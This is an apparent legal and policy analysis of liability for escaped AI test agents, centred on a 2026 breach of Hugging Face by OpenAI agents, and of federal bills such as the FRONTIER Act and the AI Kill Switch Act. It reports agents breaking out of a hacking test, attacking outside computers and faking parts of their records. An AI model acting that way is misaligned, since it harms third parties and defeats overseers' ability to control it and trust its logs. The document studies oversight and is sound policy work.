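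To prove **breach**, the plaintiff must show that the developer was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been. The court would consider how likely an escape was, how much harm it could do and what it would have cost to prevent. If closing one connection would have kept the agent inside, the court would probably find a breach. If the agent used a flaw that no specialist knew about, the developer has a better defence, though the plaintiff could reply that a developer testing hacking ability should expect agents to find new flaws.

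**Causation.** The haulage company must show that the records would have survived if the developer had taken proper care, and that this kind of damage was foreseeable. The developer's logs may settle this quickly, if the haulage company can get them. The developer might also blame the contractor that ran the network, or say that the haulage company used a weak password. In California, a victim's own carelessness reduces its compensation but doesn't end its claim.

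**Loss.** The haulage company must have suffered harm that negligence law compensates. This could be the hardest point because of the economic loss rule.

### When the loss is only money

In general, a person can't recover purely financial losses caused by negligence unless they also suffered an injury or damage to their property. The main exceptions are for people with a special relationship to the defendant. The rule exists because one accident can cost thousands of people money, and courts don't want a single mistake to create unlimited claims.

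In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of households to move out temporarily. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. The California Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019 because they claimed only lost income, not property damage.

The haulage company might avoid the rule if the court treats the deleted records as damaged property, but courts have disagreed about this. Its customers, whose goods arrived late, probably couldn't recover their lost sales. A company whose data an agent only read would also struggle to recover its losses, even if it spent heavily on investigating the intrusion and replacing passwords.

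The federal hacking law expressly covers those response costs, but only if the access was intentional. A victim of careless access can sue for negligence but may not recover the response costs. The victim of an escaped test agent can therefore have a large bill and no easy claim against the company that caused it.

### How frameworks and custom shape the standard of care

Judges and juries have little experience of what a reasonable AI developer does, so they would probably look at what other developers do and at what the defendant promised in its own safety framework. If most developers physically disconnect their test networks, a company that relied on a software filter instead would have to explain why.

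Following the industry's custom isn't a complete defence. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the tugs' owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Several frontier AI developers had similar escapes in 2026, and by the same reasoning, the fact that others made the same mistake doesn't show that any of them took reasonable care.

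A company's own rules are usually evidence of what it considered necessary, though they don't set the legal standard on their own. If a developer promised constant monitoring and didn't provide it, the plaintiff has good evidence against it. Like California's framework law, this may encourage lawyers to write vaguer promises. But a developer with no written precautions would look careless too, so a vague framework also carries some legal risk. The White House Accord and the audits under it may also become evidence of industry practice.

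Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce a safeguard, including the risks considered and who approved it. Such a record can help a careful company defend itself, but it will help the plaintiff if the company ignored a warning.

### Is a model a product?

Product liability can be easier to prove than negligence, because a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. One common test for a defect is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A plaintiff in a federal case makes that kind of claim about OpenAI's systems in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

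Product liability law developed around physical goods such as cars and ladders. Courts have often treated software as a service, and they have hesitated to apply product liability to ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms. A chatbot's bad advice resembles the guide in some ways, but design choices such as giving the chatbot a voice that seems human or omitting an age check are more like the design of a physical product.

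The best-known ruling comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Her lawyers at Tech Justice Law describe the 2024 suit, on their *Ensuring AI Safety* project page, as the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

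OpenAI faces similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for defective design and negligence over his conversations with ChatGPT. By November 2026 at least eight states were suing the company over harm to users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm and violence, among other things. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving the model.

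These cases may do little for the victims of escaped test agents. Product liability normally applies to goods that a company has sold or otherwise put on the market, not to a research prototype that the developer hasn't released. A product liability claim would fit better if a customer bought an agent and a design fault caused it to damage someone else's computers. Even then, purely financial losses would be hard to recover.

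### The suits over the 2026 breaches

| Plaintiff | Date in 2026 | Main legal basis | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Suit on 1 June; request for an injunction on 28 September | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | No new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party; damages; penalties of up to $10,000 per violation |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | 29 September | Unfair competition, based on California's hacking law | An order against unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents; legal fees |
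| California | 16 November | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices; surrender of profits; $2,500 per violation from each defendant |

Florida's case began as a complaint about ChatGPT's effects on users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, and the state named Altman personally as a defendant. Attorney General James Uthmeier later cited the Hugging Face breach and other intrusions when he asked for an injunction, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. The injunction would go well beyond compensation and stop OpenAI from developing models until an outsider approved their safeguards. A judge might doubt that a consumer protection law gives a state court that much control over a company's research.

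LASST's suit appears to be the first over the breach itself. California's hacking law applies to anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something to access it. That wording is easier to apply to a developer than the federal wording, since launching an agent can cause access. LASST says OpenAI knew that its agents were out of control. It also relies on a California statute, in force since January, that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST would still have to prove what OpenAI knew, and a defendant may still dispute causation and whether it could foresee the harm.

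To sue under the unfair competition law, LASST must also show that it lost money or property, which is harder because no agent hacked it. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief officials and others about the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and may reply that briefing people about unsafe technology is LASST's ordinary work.

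Hugging Face is the more obvious plaintiff. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to act after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't and Nvidia agreed to buy it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI. A victim that does business with the developer may reasonably decide that suing would cost more than it could win, but then the developer pays nothing for the harm.

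California can sue without having suffered a loss of its own. In his complaint, Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, yet missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The tugboat case suggests this is a weak legal defence, though it may be a fair objection to who gets sued.

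The state's public nuisance claim is less certain to succeed. A public nuisance harms a whole community, as a polluted river does. California courts used this theory in 2017 to hold paint companies liable for promoting lead paint in homes, but Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to opioid marketing in 2021. Bonta will have to show that the testing endangered a considerable number of people, but the known damage was mainly to particular computer systems.

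The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, a small sum for them. If it counted each misleading statement to the public, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was that large because the company had made so many separate communications.

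On 12 November another group of nonprofits sued five developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The nonprofits want a California court to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Courts can stop a specific unlawful practice, but a judge would be reluctant to decide how fast a whole industry may develop its technology.

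### What a lawsuit can bring into the open

A lawsuit can uncover facts even if nobody wins. During the discovery stage, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. A plaintiff could ask for the messages OpenAI's staff exchanged between the June alert and the decision to resume testing in July, which the invited investigators had agreed not to examine.

Bonta says OpenAI answered his earlier subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the company withholds evidence in the lawsuit, a judge can order it to comply, impose penalties and in extreme cases treat a disputed fact as proved.

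The public may still not see the evidence. Judges often let companies keep trade secrets and security details confidential, and lawyers' advice is usually privileged. Most civil cases also settle before trial. The terms of the Garcia settlement were private, and the companies' witnesses did not testify in open court. A victim can also settle before suing, and then neither side may have to tell anyone. No settlement over the 2026 breaches has become public.

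### Can liability make developers careful?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposes a coordinated slowdown partly because developers face enormous liabilities if their models cause real damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The economic argument is sound but limited. If a developer has to pay for the damage its agents do, it will spend money to prevent it. The law doesn't need to prescribe specific security measures, so a company that finds a cheaper way to be safe can use it.

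Lawsuits work best when the victim can identify the developer, prove the cause and collect the money. A hospital that loses $2 million because a known company's AI agent damaged its servers has a realistic case. Large developers can pay such a sum, and they would take several judgments of that size seriously.

Liability works badly for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it has, and its shareholders can't lose more than their investment. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars, the developer would go bankrupt after paying a small fraction. A disaster that costs ten times the developer's assets is no worse for it financially than one that costs exactly its assets, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the larger one.

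Insurance can cover some of the damage and make companies somewhat more careful, because an insurer may inspect a company's controls before agreeing to cover it. But insurers set prices from past losses, and escaped agents have caused few. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance also generally doesn't cover deliberate wrongdoing. Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power in 1957. Reactor operators must carry private insurance and now also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, in exchange for a cap on their liability. Frontier developers don't have to carry insurance or contribute to a fund in this way.

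Contracts can move the cost of harm to someone with less control over the model. A developer's terms may limit what it owes a customer, sometimes to roughly what the customer has paid. If a small company's AI agent then damages a stranger's computers, the stranger can sue the small company, which may be unable to recover much from the developer. The stranger can still sue the developer, because the stranger never agreed to those terms, but would have to prove that the model itself was at fault.

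Proof is often difficult. Hugging Face could not identify its attacker for several days, and OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their records. If an attacker used an open-weight model, the victim may never discover which one. Even a victim who identifies the model might have to show that the attacker couldn't have done the same with a rival's product.

Courts are also slow compared with AI development. The Garcia case took about seven months to reach its first important ruling and ended after 15 months without a trial. A developer can release several new models in that time, so a judgment about a test environment from July 2026 may arrive after similar environments have gone out of use. The judgment could still establish what care the law expects, which would guide other developers.

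## What the bills before Congress would change

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute giving every frontier developer in the country the same duties, though members had introduced several bills that would. Three of them would assign specific tasks to particular departments. The FRONTIER Act covers the most functions, the AI Kill Switch Act deals with emergencies, and a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make government testing compulsory.

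| Bill | Who would act | Main duties on developers | Penalty | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce Department and licensed private assessors | Safety framework, audits, incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Yes, if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Department of Homeland Security | Ability to shut a system down, incident reports within 15 days | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Only after an incident |
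| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Participation in government tests | At least $1 million a day | Only if the developer doesn't take part |

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader discussion draft they had released in June.

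The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license assessors. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model by the day it deploys the model, and must report serious incidents.
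- A "large" developer must also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year. It counts as large if, over the past three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A "very large" developer must also hire a licensed assessor. The thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The spending test would cover some well-funded start-ups whose sales are too small for the state laws' $500 million threshold. But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, not lower them, so if someone found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

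Much of this copies legislation from California, New York and Illinois. The largest change is that the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. A developer can comply with California's law by promising to consult experts "where appropriate", but the federal requirements could disallow that wording.

The bill also defines a reportable incident more broadly than California does. Its definition covers any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control over a model, whether or not anyone is hurt, and makes no exception for loss of control during a test. The developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

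The bill's reporting requirement could have mattered for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's staff had evidence on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal software service. If that had counted as loss of control, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An official could then have asked why OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI might have argued that it still controlled agents inside its own network. The report would also have been confidential, and the bill doesn't require anyone to warn possible victims.

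### Assessors who need a licence

As in Illinois, the yearly audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The licensed assessor has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That aim is sensible, but two honest assessors could disagree widely about whether a model meets it, because nobody has a reliable way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

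The assessor reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't hide a bad result from the government. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the assessor gives an opinion on whether that is enough. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

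The developer still chooses and pays the assessor. To offset that, the Under Secretary can require assessors to disclose their funding, and must revoke an assessor's licence if models it approved prove unacceptably dangerous, unless it had warned the developer and proposed an adequate remedy. An assessor that withheld a warning to please one client would therefore risk its whole business. The bill weakens this incentive by protecting assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. It also sets no express fine for a developer that responds to the recommendations on time but doesn't follow them, although the Under Secretary's rules might make some corrections compulsory.

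### A statutory power to stop a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that the developer uses only internally. The Secretary could restrict particular functions or users without shutting down the whole model. The government lacked those options in June, when Commerce forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline.

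The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings. Every order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

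These rules would be fairer than restricting a model by letter on a Friday afternoon. But courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A model could therefore stay offline for more than twice the 18 days Fable 5 did before an ordinary legal challenge was possible.

Section 8 would also be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some uses of export law, but perhaps not all, because Commerce could still say it was acting for another reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign military.

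### A federal floor or a ceiling

The most disputed part of the FRONTIER Act is section 9(b), which would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, so it appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new". State attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules, and states could keep laws that protect children or apply to businesses generally.

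The June draft had a broader clause that would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Some accounts still attribute the three-year limit to the FRONTIER Act, which does not contain it.

The ban on state rules in Section 9 also starts too early. It has no delay, while the federal duty to publish a framework begins a year after enactment. If the ban covers SB 53, developers could spend that year with no enforceable framework duty under either law. Congress could easily fix this by delaying the ban. The institute that campaigns for compulsory audits called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date", according to Capitol Releases, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

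Critics objected more broadly to the June draft's preemption of state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the draft turned a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but considered it harmful overall because of its preemption clause.

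A state could require developers to report incidents within 24 hours only if federal law let states set deadlines stricter than its own 72-hour limit. The federal limit would override California's 15-day limit whether or not stricter state deadlines were allowed.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would make section 9(b) a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws remain in force. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text had not been published, and as far as public reporting shows, it still had not been by early December. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the new version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

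The missing text matters because "more protective" is hard to define. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The FRONTIER Act's limit is $1 million, but each day counts as a separate violation. New York's maximum fine is therefore larger for a repeat violation that lasts one day, but smaller for one that lasts a month. Congress would have to decide who compares the laws and whether to compare them as a whole or clause by clause.

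A federal floor wouldn't end the industry's complaint about differing state rules. At an event covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA called for "a harmonized national approach" and warned that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses. Most duties in the frontier safety laws don't apply to small businesses, however. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested at the same event that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would leave states with less reason to add their own.

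### The AI Kill Switch Act

Also on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users and suspend suspicious accounts. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would write the rules within 90 days of enactment.

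A company has to comply only if the computing power used to develop its system costs more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test could leave out new models, the ones people know least about. GPT-6 Astra, for example, came out in September 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. Homeland Security could avoid this by treating ChatGPT as the system, whichever model it runs, and the bill lets the department update the definitions. A company that only publishes weights for download would probably fall outside the bill.

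Companies must report an incident to Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. After consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the department can order a slowdown, a shutdown or another proportionate step. It must then check that the company obeyed, if necessary by inspecting its premises. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. A request to reconsider doesn't suspend the order.

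The sponsors' press release describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The bill's text is narrower, because the Department of Homeland Security can act only once it determines that an incident "has occurred". If staff discovered that a model was likely to escape, the department would have to wait until the model escaped.

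### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

As written, the bill probably would not treat the agents' attack on Hugging Face as a reportable incident. Such an incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test when they attacked. Homeland Security could argue that the exception ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the bill does not require a controlled environment for "other structured testing".

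It is also uncertain whether the bill would cover the two models involved in the attack. The research prototype behind most of the attack was never available to customers. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but the bill's revenue test is based on the previous year's revenue.

A shutdown order would have come too late in any case, because Hugging Face had stopped the agents a week before OpenAI realised they were its own. The 15-day limit wouldn't have sped up disclosure either, since OpenAI told the public the day after it found out. A stronger version of the bill would end the exception once a model enters an outsider's computer and let the department act on good evidence that a model is going to escape.

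### Compulsory testing before release

In September 2025, Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and give the department any information it needs, which may include code, training data and weights. The bill sets no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) said it did. A developer that takes part and provides the information may release its model even if the test results are terrible.

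The bill would require testing but not government approval before release. It would give the government more power than Executive Order 14409, which lets developers decline testing. The department would test for loss of control, deception of the model's operators and threats to infrastructure, as well as for weapons. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, which could include licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

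The bill sets no timetable for the tests, so the Energy Department could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more documents. The developer couldn't lawfully release the model until it had supplied what the department needed, and the bill provides no appeal. A deadline for the department would prevent most of these delays without weakening the tests.

The release ban also applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, including when the developer publishes its weights, so it wouldn't restrict tests inside the company. But the duty to participate begins when a developer takes steps to start a training run, so under the bill the department could have asked OpenAI about its research prototype before the July breach.

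Later proposals include a September bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed letting people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking, which could help victims who can't prove intent under the existing hacking law. Senator Mark Warner wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models. Republican leader John Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar were also working on a bill but had not released it by mid-September.

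### Objections to the bills

Opponents of federal rules worry most about losing to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would "lose our edge to China" if Congress imposed a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This is a serious objection to the Sanders–Casar pause, since Chinese developers wouldn't have to stop, but it has little force against a 72-hour incident report, which doesn't delay anything. Obernolte replies that the FRONTIER Act focuses on the largest developers and would keep the country in the lead by giving companies clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

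According to a statement in a release from Rep. Lieu's office, developers who can monitor and shut down their agents "will ship faster" because customers will trust them with more important work. This may be true of a kill switch, but it doesn't address the concern that open-ended government tests would cause delays. Hawley responds to that concern that the administration already does some testing informally and that he wants to put "a little more process around it". A developer may well prefer a written procedure to informal requests from the White House, as long as the procedure has an end date.

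Regulation can also go wrong if the regulator becomes too close to the industry or to the president. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would choose the Under Secretary and could overrule that official on emergency orders. A Secretary could treat a friendly company leniently and suspend a critic's model. The written findings, hearings and notices to Congress would make this harder to hide. Trahan says her bill would put responsibility "out in the open" at Commerce instead of inside the national security agencies.

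Limited government capacity may be the most practical problem. None of the three bills authorises money for the new work, apart from fees to cover developers' registration under the FRONTIER Act. Commerce, whose existing testing centre is small, would have 180 days to write several sets of technical rules. Licensed private assessors would do much of the work, but Commerce would need staff who can tell a good assessor from a bad one. The Energy Department has more technical staff and secure laboratories, though it would also need people who understand frontier models.

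### What could pass, and when

Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current session ends on 3 January, but that looks unlikely because the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. The year-end defence bill has a better chance of becoming law, and House leaders of both parties support adding chip export limits to it. Those limits would affect who can buy American chips, but not how American developers test their models. Any safety bills that haven't passed by 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

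The new Democratic majorities make hearings and committee votes much more likely. Lieu will chair the House Democratic caucus, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, is joining the House. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the 56 Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans if every member votes.

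Although Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", his administration asked Congress in March for a light national standard to replace differing state rules. That proposal could be the basis of a deal in which Democrats get compulsory audits and Trump gets preemption. Trahan's move from a federal ceiling to a floor, which would let states set stricter rules, makes such a deal harder because it takes away most of what the White House wanted. If she returned to a ceiling, she could lose Democrats, including Lieu, who says he would reject one.

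Committees will also compete for control of AI legislation. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and the AI Kill Switch Act to a third committee. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer hasn't given his position. Bills handled by different committees could conflict. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department's emergency orders the only legal route for stopping an imminent catastrophe. If Congress passed both House bills unchanged, a developer that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that the department had no power to issue it.

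Voters want something done about AI. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans thought it was developing too fast. A narrow law on incident reports may be the easiest place to start, because it wouldn't delay any model, the White House task force already wants such reports, and both House bills would require them.
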